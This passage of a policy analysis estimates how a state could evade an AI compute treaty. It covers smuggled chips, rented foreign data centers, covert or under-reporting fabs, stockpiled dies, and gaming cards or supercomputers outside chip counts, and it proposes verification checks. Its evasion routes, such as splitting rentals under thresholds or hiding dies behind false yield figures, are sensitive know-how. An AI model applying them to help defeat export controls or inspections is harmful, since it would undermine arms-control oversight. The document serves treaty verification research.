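Epoch's own simulation draws each input repeatedly from a range of values and gives a median of 530,000 for this side. The result depends most on the detection rate. If the public learns of only 10% of smuggling, the same 153,000 implies 1.5 million H100e, while at 80% it implies about 190,000. Epoch based its 25% rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Nobody has measured the rate for chips.

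For its second estimate, Epoch starts from the black market in China and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, mostly selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass brokers. The median is 700,000 H100e. The two estimates overlap, which is some reassurance, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both and the ranges for vendors come from CNAS's earlier model.

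CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It drew on reports from six news outlets and on 132 online listings, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the listing data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch compares the two models like this:

| Estimate | Median chips | Median H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
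|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |

For 2024, the two estimates give similar numbers of chips. Epoch's figure in H100 equivalents is about 50% higher because it assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. By Epoch's median estimates, smuggled compute then tripled in 2025, mainly because smugglers switched to newer Blackwell chips such as the B200. A verifier who only counted chips would have seen a much smaller increase.

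### Renting chips that never move

Epoch's totals leave out chips that Chinese companies use over the internet in other countries. This seemed legal until recently. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export because the supplier ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 the bureau banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China but didn't say whether rented computing counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centers then multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and that much of their capacity served Chinese customers.

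Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites IFP data suggesting that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the share had been a quarter at the end of 2025, when China held about 1.9 million H100e at home, rented chips would have added about 630,000 H100e, roughly Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

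The United States closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. They also need a license to send these chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Nvidia paused server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries within a week of the rule taking effect, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

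National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. That may be low enough to slow a Chinese company's training of frontier models, but it would be far too high under MIRI's draft treaty, because 750 H100s at the speed in the MIRI example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 days. The limit applies to one data center or to several that share computing work, so a customer could rent 700 H100s in each of five unconnected data centers without exceeding it.

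Renting would defeat a treaty that relies on counting chips, because every chip in a rented data center is in its place with the right serial number and only the customer's name is false. Inspectors would have to find out who is paying and what the chips are doing. The November rule is a useful model for finding out who is paying. It requires data centers to check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, even indirectly, and requires exporters to treat a data center's refusal to answer as a warning sign. A government could still put several intermediaries between itself and the data center, and honest operators might never learn whom they were serving.

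But renting chips has drawbacks for a cheating state. The operator can switch the chips off, and the state has to leave its data and model weights on machines in another country, whose intelligence services may be interested in them. Rented chips suit a short secret training run better than a breakout, when the host would probably cut the customer off. A state could avoid that risk by building its own data center in a friendly country outside the agreement, but it would have to get chips there, and the sellers would know about the site.

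Investigators would also have an easier job if they could tell from a finished model which chips trained it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said on X in November 2026 that his research had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Singh reports. Some infer that training hardware can be identified from a model's weights, but this should count as unconfirmed until independent researchers test such a method on models whose training hardware is known. Even a reliable test would not show whether the developers had smuggled the chips or rented them legally in Malaysia.

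### When the government is the buyer

Under a treaty, a government could run the smuggling itself. It could send equipment on military aircraft or in diplomatic shipments and tell its customs officers which containers to ignore. Chinese buyers already have some of this advantage, since Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted. Price would also matter less to a government. At the prices in the Super Micro case, 100,000 H100e cost about $1.8 billion, and Epoch puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. A government that wanted a covert project badly enough could pay $3.5 billion.

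A government would also leave fewer traces in the market. Much of the evidence behind the CNAS and Epoch estimates exists because Chinese resellers advertise for customers, so reporters can call and ask about prices. A state project could buy through two or three front companies and never post a listing. Epoch's 25% detection rate is probably too high for a state project, though large orders would still attract attention, as Company-1's did.

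Chip sellers would be easier to police under an agreement than they are under export controls. Nvidia and its partners have earned money on every chip that Chinese buyers obtained through third countries, and the Bureau that polices them is small. CNAS calculates that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the Bureau's annual budget for export enforcement. A treaty could require sellers to report every transfer of a chip from the factory onwards, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and a buyer in Thailand would have to show its chips to inspectors for as long as it owned them. For export controls, CNAS similarly recommends notices of re-exports and sales, and software that lets owners prove that their chips are not in China. The Tech Portal reports that Washington has also hidden trackers in some shipments. The parties to an agreement could monitor shipments openly,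 using seals.

All of this depends on countries that may not have signed. If Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates stayed out, a state could buy chips there without breaking local law, and inspectors would have no right to visit its front company. The United States now threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its rule with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. It can do so because the chips depend on American technology, and China has no comparable leverage over American purchases. But the American government would have little reason to smuggle, because American companies design most of the chips. If it cheated, it would more likely leave some chips out of its declaration.

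Penalties are weaker when a government is behind the scheme. The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge, but an American court could not reach a Chinese official who ran the same operation from Beijing. It could reach brokers, shippers and warehouse staff in other countries, who are also the people most likely to talk. CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, whose tips have led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Under a treaty, the parties would have to finance the rewards themselves, since a cheating state is unlikely to pay its fines.

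### Yield, time and signatures

The documented cases give a rough idea of what each route can deliver to private smugglers.

| Route | Yield | Time | What gave it away, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company buying servers (Super Micro case) | 70,000 to 141,000 H100e in all, about 29,000 of them in a few weeks | About two years | Orders too large for the buyer's data centers, holds by compliance staff, camera footage |
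| Cloud company as a front (Megaspeed, alleged) | Up to 111,000 H100e | Two to three years | Imports that exceed the equipment on site |
| Straw buyers and false labels (Operation Gatekeeper) | About 1,800 H100e | Eight months | Wire transfers from China, detained shipments |
| University purchases | 56 chips | Six months | Public contracts |
| Renting abroad | About 750 H100e for each data center under the US limit, possibly hundreds of thousands without one | Days or weeks, if capacity is free | Customer and payment records, traffic to the renting state |

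For a project that needs only a few hundred chips, renting is the fastest and least conspicuous of these routes. A state that wants 100,000 H100e of its own would have to use front companies and probably start a year or more ahead. In the Super Micro case, the alleged pace of 29,000 H100e in a few weeks came after a long build-up, during which prosecutors say the defendants grew bolder. Sustaining that pace would bring in 100,000 H100e in under three months, but compliance departments across the industry would be likely to notice such a large buyer.

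The mismatch between the chips a company claims to run and the electricity it uses is the hardest trace to remove. Even at the H100's 700 watts each, Company-1's 80,000 chips would have drawn 56 megawatts before cooling. The defendants could forge a lease for the space, but an investigator could have asked the local power company whether it was supplying close to that much.

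## Making chips in undeclared factories

Smuggled chips appear in their makers' sales records, but no company abroad would have a record of chips a state made in secret. A secret factory could also keep producing for years. But the state would have to build one of the most complicated kinds of factory, or hide part of the output of a factory that inspectors already know about.

### What a chip factory needs

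Chipmakers build circuits on round silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, then cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists what this takes: design software and licensed circuit blocks, manufacturing equipment and materials, technical knowledge, and skilled people. A government with its own chip industry can copy the designs and software for a secret plant, but it can't copy the equipment.

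The hardest machines to obtain are those for lithography, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on the wafer. The most precise use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells them, and export controls have kept them out of China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced of these, immersion DUV machines, shine the light through a layer of water to sharpen the printed pattern. They can make 7-nanometer chips, a generation that TSMC introduced in 2018, by printing each layer in several passes. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate.

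A small secret plant might need only two immersion lithography machines. If each wafer passes through such a machine 35 times, a plant processing 5,000 wafers a month would need 175,000 passes. One machine handling 150 wafers an hour around the clock could complete 108,000 passes a month. A verifier would have to account for almost every lithography machine in the country to rule out a plant of that size by counting them.

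The plant would also need equipment to etch, coat, clean and inspect the wafers. Chinese companies make a growing share of this equipment, and American Affairs expects that by 2028 new Chinese factories will be able to run with half their tools made in China. Foreign suppliers' sales records will therefore reveal less about what a Chinese factory contains.

A finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that only a few firms can make, and advanced packaging to join it to the dies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that TSMC dominates advanced packaging and that no alternative matches its scale or yield. China has some domestic equipment for simpler packaging. The lithography machines sold by the Chinese manufacturer SMEE are mainly used for this.

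Finally, the plant would need steady power and water and many experienced engineers. In a 2021 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, seven semiconductor experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in making chip equipment. China could transfer engineers from SMIC, its leading chipmaker, but their former colleagues would notice they were gone.

### What a small plant could produce

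A plant's output of accelerators follows from its wafers:

chips per year = 12 × wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. The formula gives the most chips the plant could finish with unlimited memory and packaging. If either runs short, it limits output instead.

Consider a plant that processes 5,000 wafers a month. That is a sixth of the roughly 30,000 advanced wafers a month that Chinese chipmakers made in 2025, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. A standard wafer, 300 millimeters across, has room for about 76 dies of 700 square millimeters, a plausible size for a large accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC but gives no percentage, so the 40% yield used here is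 an assumption. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs 60% as well as an H100. The calculation is then:

- 5,000 wafers a month make 60,000 wafers a year.
- At about 30 good dies per wafer, they yield 1.8 million dies.
- Two dies per chip give 900,000 chips.
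- At 0.6 H100e each, they are worth 540,000 H100e a year.

In theory, this small plant would supply more computing power than smuggling, which brought China about 480,000 H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. At a 20% yield, however, it would make only 270,000 H100e.

The supply of memory cuts the total much further. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of HBM. The United States had put HBM under export controls in December 2024. The 1.5 million dies are enough for 750,000 Ascend 910Cs, so the shortage reduced Huawei's possible output by at least 60%. The secret plant would need memory for 900,000 chips, three times the most that Huawei could finish under that estimate. If the government gave the plant all the memory Huawei had in 2025,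 the plant could make up to 300,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, and Huawei's legal production would stop.

A state could smuggle high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its secret plant. But if it can do that, it can probably also smuggle in Nvidia accelerators, which already include the memory and don't require the state to run a factory.

Lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, which could make a secret plant harder to run. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in servicing rules and in checks after a sale let Chinese factories keep restricted tools running. Under an agreement, suppliers could refuse to service any machine whose location inspectors had not confirmed. A secret plant would then have to rely on its own technicians and on parts from dismantled machines.

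The factory also takes years to start. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and needed about five years to begin producing chips there. It builds faster in Taiwan, where a new factory might take two or three years. Suppose a secret plant takes three years to build, processes a quarter of its planned wafers in the first year of production and half in the second, both at a 20% yield, and reaches full volume at 40% in the third:

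| Year of the project | H100e that the dies allow | H100e that the memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 68,000 | 180,000 | 68,000 |
| 5 | 135,000 | 180,000 | 135,000 |
| 6 | 540,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |

After six years the state would have about 383,000 H100e, less than smugglers probably delivered in 2025 alone. A secret factory becomes a better source of chips than smuggling only if the state can also expand its memory supply and the agreement lasts long enough.

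### What China can make in late 2026

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, even though the company sells its chips openly:

| Source of the estimate | Huawei's AI chips in 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire (all Chinese firms) | 200,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000 to 300,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | |
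| McGuire's median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire's high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Wall Street Journal, relayed by World Journal | about 750,000 | about 1.5 million |

The Journal's sources put 2025 output at about twice most earlier estimates, possibly because they count smaller chips too. The 2026 total includes about 750,000 of the new Ascend 950 series. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. But if Huawei ships 1.5 million chips and each does half the work of an H100, the total is 750,000 H100e, almost five times the low end of IFP's range.

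Analysts also disagree about who made Huawei's earlier chips. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips. SemiAnalysis says Huawei has relied mainly on SMIC, which has processed tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend die.

A state could also cheat without a new chip factory by finishing dies it had already stockpiled. If a quarter of the TSMC dies were still in storage, a state could turn that quarter into about 225,000 H100e by adding memory and packaging. A baseline declaration should therefore cover unpackaged dies as well as finished accelerators.

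HBM remains China's main weakness. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume, although Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Huawei may be using a foreign stockpile or an undisclosed domestic supplier. Inspectors would need to know which, because a count of the memory would give them an upper bound on the number of accelerators Huawei could have finished.

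China aims to expand output at 7 and 5 nanometers to 100,000 wafers a month within two years and 500,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is adding two factories, though it is unclear who owns them. Demand is growing too, and Huawei conceded at its September 2026 conference that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). While the shortage lasts, a secret plant would take machines and engineers away from legal factories.

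Chinese chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. When McGuire compared them in December 2025, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei then planned no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei moved up the planned release of that chip's training version by three quarters, to about the beginning of 2027.

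This gap matters a great deal for economic competition but less for an agreement that limits the absolute amount of compute. Under MIRI's draft treaty, 27 Ascend 910Cs would exceed the 16 H100e limit for an unregistered cluster.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese government project, with extensive help from Huawei, had built a prototype EUV machine. The AI Futures Project recounts that the team used parts from older ASML machines, bought components secondhand through intermediaries and assigned about 100 recent graduates to reverse-engineering. The machine can reportedly produce some EUV light but is far from producing working chips. People in the project said it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, according to a copy of the report on SemiWiki.

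The AI Futures Project estimates how long the remaining work might take by comparing the prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometer production with ASML's EUV machines in 2020, so at the same pace China would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of China's EUV program, gives 2038 to 2044. For domestic immersion DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometer production, the two methods together give 2032 to 2038.

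These forecasts rest on ASML's experience alone. China can skip approaches that failed for ASML, steal designs, and use AI to speed up the engineering. But its chipmakers are less experienced than those that helped ASML, and its suppliers are weaker. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's progress than the AI Futures Project and expects China to have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines spent 13 years at a stage that could be called pre-commercial, so his EUV forecast may be compatible with the AI Futures Project's.

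The forecasts also concern large-scale commercial production. A government running a covert plant could accept slow machines and wasted wafers, so it might be able to use domestic lithography a few years earlier than a company would. The 7-nanometer plant in the example wouldn't need EUV, since imported DUV machines would be enough.

### Hidden factories, hidden lines and false production figures

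*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes three ways to produce chips secretly. A state could build an undeclared factory, put undeclared machines inside a declared one, or ship chips out of a declared factory without reporting them.

A wholly secret factory has to get everything it needs from outside without attracting attention, so the main check is to watch the companies that sell chipmaking machines and materials. Scher and Thiergart consider a covert supply chain very difficult to build and think that international rules with whistleblower programs may be enough to detect one. China's EUV project gives their view some support, because the government kept it secret for a time but insiders eventually talked to Reuters.

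A hidden production line is easier to supply inside a known factory than at a secret site. Chemicals, silicon and spare parts are already delivered there, the staff have a reason to be in the building, and the site already uses a lot of power. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC factories joined by a bridge, with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. They work as one factory, but American rules treat them as two, and only one was on the US trade blacklist. Under an agreement, a state could use the same layout to send wafers from a monitored building to an unmonitored one for some production steps. Inspectors would have to treat the whole connected site as one factory, compare its floor plan with the rooms they find, and search for machines missing from the register.

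Under-reporting needs no extra machines, and the state can blame low yield for the missing chips. If a declared factory made accelerators from 10,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield but reported 38%, it would hide about 180,000 dies a year, or 55,000 H100e. Yields vary from month to month even at factories that report accurately, so such a small difference would look ordinary. If China reached its goal of 500,000 advanced wafers a month, leaving 1% of them unreported would give it the output of the entire secret plant in the example.

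The stolen dies would also be easy to move. At 30 good dies per wafer, about 110 wafers would yield 1,000 H100e and fit in five standard carrying cases. Inspectors could make theft much harder by counting wafers as they enter the factory, keeping the electronic test results for each die and watching the factory destroy the dies that fail. The 2023 paper recommends continuous monitoring at the factory's exits, and *How to Catch a GPU* would track each chip through testing, packaging and installation. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspection of chip factories could begin within a year. Packaging plants need inspectors too, because a state that hid dies would have to package them with memory somewhere.

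### Yield, time and signatures

The yields here are illustrative and use the assumptions above. The time for a hidden line is a rough guess.

| Method | Possible yield | Time needed | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret factory, 5,000 wafers a month | 180,000 H100e a year with Huawei's 2025 memory supply, 540,000 without a shortage | Three to five years before the first chips | Missing lithography machines, orders for parts and materials, engineers who leave known employers |
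| Hidden line in a known factory | 108,000 H100e a year for each 1,000 wafers a month, if memory allows | One to two years | Machines or rooms missing from the declared plan, more materials than the output explains |
| Under-reported yield | 55,000 H100e a year for two points at 10,000 wafers a month | None, if the factory is already running | Test records that don't match the reports, lower yields than at similar factories, memory use above the declared output |
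| Stored dies | 225,000 H100e if a quarter of TSMC's Ascend dies remain | Months, for packaging | Memory purchases, packaging work with no declared source of dies |

A government that wanted covert compute soon after signing an agreement would get more of it by reporting false figures or using stored dies than by building a new factory. The Plan A team's estimate of diverted chips, discussed in *Additional research for Plan A*, covers only the start of the deal, so any output a state hid in later years would add to that estimate.

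Secret factories become more of a threat the longer an agreement lasts. Plan A would run until 2040, and the AI Futures Project expects China to make its own immersion DUV machines well before then. Foreign suppliers could then no longer tell inspectors how many lithography machines China had. *How to Catch a GPU* says covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today but expects them to become feasible as the amount of compute that an agreement must control falls. A line that processed only 100 wafers a month could make nearly 11,000 H100e a year if it had enough memory, though it would still need at least one of each essential machine.

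MIRI's draft treaty restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. *If Anyone Builds It* explains in the notes to Article VI that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many years. The drafters especially fear that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

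## Training on consumer GPUs, CPUs, FPGAs and supercomputers

A state may be able to train AI without hidden accelerators by using chips that an agreement doesn't count. Scher and Thiergart expect verifiers to label certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. The excluded hardware could include gaming graphics cards (GPUs), server processors (CPUs), FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits), accelerators just under the cutoff for AI chips, and national supercomputers for science.

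### How the hardware compares

A chip's speed on 16-bit numbers determines how long a training run takes, and its memory determines how many chips must share one model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 16 bytes of memory per weight, because training stores gradients and several working copies alongside the weights. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, limits how much of the chip's speed is usable. The links between chips limit how many can work on one model.

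| Chip | Speed, trillion 16-bit operations per second | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 419 | 0.42 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s, through the host computer |
| Nvidia H20 (below the US threshold of 2023) | 148 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| LX2 (CPU with matrix units) | about 240 | 0.24 | 32 GB fast, 256 GB slower | 4 TB/s for the fast part | 200 GB/s for each pair |
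| SW26010-Pro (Sunway supercomputer) | 55 | 0.06 | 96 GB | 0.3 TB/s | Shared network |
| AMD Alveo V80 (FPGA) | roughly 20 to 50 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 32 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 100 GB/s |

FPGAs are the least promising. Matching one H100 would take 20 to 50 of AMD's V80 cards, which list at about $9,500 each, so it would cost at least $190,000, six times the price of the H100. Ordinary server CPUs are also weak, mainly because they read memory slowly. Intel's fastest CPUs read about 0.8 TB/s. In 2021 the startup ThirdAI announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on CPUs, but it was a recommendation model. Such models are unusually easy to train on CPUs because their data consist mostly of zeros.

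The H20, Nvidia's slowed-down export chip, would be a better choice for a cheating state because it has more memory than an H100 and connects to other chips just as fast. About 107 H20s equal 16 H100e. If an agreement counted only chips above a certain speed, a state could own any number of H20s without declaring them, and its chip designers could make other chips just under the limit.

### 100,000 H100e from gaming cards

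An RTX 5090 card performs 419 trillion operations per second, so about 236,000 of them match 100,000 H100s in raw speed. At the launch price of $1,999 they would cost $472 million, compared with $3.1 billion for the H100s. Shops have often charged much more, but the cards would still be cheaper at several times the launch price. They would draw 136 megawatts at full load, almost twice as much as the H100s, not counting cooling or the 59,000 computers needed to hold them at four cards each.

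Memory is a surprisingly small limitation. Together the cards would have 7.6 petabytes, compared with 8 petabytes for the H100s, and about a quarter more memory bandwidth. But each card holds less, so a model with 100 billion weights would occupy 50 cards in 13 computers instead of 20 H100s in three servers, and more of the traffic would have to cross the network.

The network is the main weakness of a gaming cluster. Suppose that the H100s spend 90% of each training step computing and 10% exchanging data, with 50 GB/s of network capacity per chip. If each gaming computer has a 100-gigabit network connection, its four cards get about 3 GB/s each. The whole cluster can then move data at 740 TB/s instead of 5,000 TB/s, so the exchange takes 6.8 times as long:

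time per step = 0.9 + 0.1 × 6.8 = 1.58

The cluster would run at 63% of the H100s' speed and provide about 63,000 H100e. With ordinary 10-gigabit connections, the exchange would take 68 times as long and the cluster would provide 13,000 H100e.

Even these figures are probably too high. The calculation leaves out traffic inside each H100 server, where the chips have links about seven times as fast as a gaming card's. Nvidia's specifications for earlier gaming cards also list half the speed when the chip keeps running totals in 32 bits, as training usually does. If that holds for the RTX 5090, matching the H100s would take about 470,000 cards. But developers can train in ways that exchange data less often, which matters even more for clusters in separate places.

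Published training runs on gaming cards have used far fewer than 236,000 cards. In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University reported that their software, MEPipe, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 64 RTX 4090 cards at 35% of the cards' top speed. They calculated that this was 2.5 times as cost-effective as using Nvidia's A100 accelerators. The 64 cards are equivalent to about 21 H100e, so MIRI's draft treaty would have required the cluster to be in a declared facility. Card failures alone would make a run on 236,000 cards hard to manage.

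### Converting supercomputers into H100e

The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, is a poor guide to their value for AI because it measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. China's LineShine has led the list since June 2026, with a 64-bit peak of 2.74 exaflops, or 2.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. An H100 performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive* (2026). By this measure, LineShine appears equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

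At the precision AI uses, LineShine amounts to perhaps a tenth of that. The machine has 45,360 LX2 processors, which are CPUs with built-in units for the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on. If each does 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the total is 10.9 exaflops, or about 11,000 H100e. The 240 trillion figure is an estimate, double the 32-bit peak implied by the results in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (ITPro, 2026) reports that LineShine scored 7.92 exaflops, which would be about 8,000 H100e, on a benchmark that mixes low and high precision.

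Sunway, an older Chinese supercomputer, has 102,400 processors. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives each a 16-bit peak of 55.3 trillion operations per second, for a total of about 5,700 H100e. Each processor reads memory at only 307 GB/s, according to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), but that is high relative to its computing speed. The network is a bigger problem, because each group of 256 nodes shares 48 connections to the rest of the machine.

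Newer scientific machines with accelerators pack more AI compute into less space. The US Department of Energy's Lux ranks 14th on the November 2026 TOP500 list, but its roughly 4,000 AMD accelerators reach 20 exaflops on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That is about 10,000 H100e, roughly as much as LineShine, though Lux has less than an eighth of LineShine's 64-bit speed.

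### Training runs on these machines

In 2022 Chinese researchers reported using BaGuaLu, a training system for the Sunway supercomputer, to run a model with 14.5 trillion weights on more than 37 million of the machine's processor cores at over 1 exaflop. At 16 bytes per weight, the model needs 232 terabytes of memory, and Sunway has almost 10,000. The run was meant to demonstrate speed and scale and did not produce a competitive model. But a machine that sustained 1 exaflop would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

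In 2026 Zhou and colleagues used two exascale machines to train a model that predicts how materials behave. They reached 1.2 exaflops on LineShine, 24% of its 32-bit peak, and 1.0 exaflops, or 35.5% of peak, on a system with about 45,000 GPUs. They rate each of those GPUs at 470 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the second machine is equivalent to about 21,000 H100e. Their method needs 32-bit numbers and extra calculations that language models don't, so the figures don't transfer directly to them. The work does show that LineShine can train a model with 11.5 billion weights at full scale. For comparison, *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), software for training language models on up to 12,288 GPUs, averages 32.9% of peak.

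Maruccia's *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen center that runs LineShine says it also uses the machine for large-scale language model training. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) mentions inference with large models but not training.

Western researchers have trained complete language models on public supercomputers. Vooturi and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens, using 3,072 GPU tiles (each half of an Intel accelerator), about 2.4% of the American machine Aurora. The model averaged 67.0 on standard tests, close to the 68.5 of a similar open model. Vooturi's model uses only 1.3 billion of its weights for each token, so by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval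 under the draft treaty. The team also ran a model with 220 billion weights on 12,288 tiles, and each tile still did about 90% as much work as in a small run.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes a French run on the Jean Zay supercomputer that took 574,564 H100-hours over about three months. That is about 5% of the hours available in a year on Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s, so a state could present a run of that size as one of many scientific projects. At 50% utilization on 16-bit numbers, all of these chips together would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 days. If an agreement exempted research centers, a state could train forbidden models on such machines even if every H100 elsewhere were counted.

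### What should count as an AI chip

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies AI chips by features such as low-precision arithmetic, dedicated matrix units and high-bandwidth memory. By this standard, LineShine's CPU looks like an AI chip. But matrix units are spreading to everyday devices. *SMEPilot* (2026) lists them in Apple's M4, two recent phone processors and newer versions of the Kunpeng 920, a Chinese server CPU. Intel and AMD have also agreed on a standard for AI work on their CPUs, although TechSpot reports that they don't aim to replace GPUs in large-scale training. A definition based on matrix units alone would cover millions of phones and laptops.

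A performance threshold for each chip doesn't work well either. The main threshold in the US export rules of 2023 is 4,800 units of total processing performance. The RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, scores about 6,700, while the LX2, the processor in the world's top-ranked supercomputer, scores about 3,900. A verifier using this threshold alone would count the gaming card and miss the supercomputer processor.

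Limiting the total compute in a linked cluster avoids this problem. MIRI's draft treaty does this with a limit of 16 H100e, and 38 RTX 5090 cards, costing about $76,000 in total at launch prices, would reach it. This is an argument for covering every class of chip, since a state could otherwise exceed the limit with consumer hardware. Better algorithms would also make weak hardware more useful over time. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are getting better at training over many small sites, which makes it riskier to exclude any of those sites.

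The main objections to including gaming cards are the cost and the demands on inspectors' time. Scher and colleagues say verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, which gaming cards are not. Inspectors who had to register animation studios, universities and internet cafés would have less time to look for the large clusters that matter most. No government could produce a reliable list of graphics cards in private homes, so adding those cards to the baseline declaration would make honest mistakes much more common and cheating harder to spot.

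Supercomputers are few and easy to list, but inspectors would struggle to get access to them. *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) lists nuclear weapons design as one reason to build such machines, and America's El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let foreign inspectors see what these machines are calculating.

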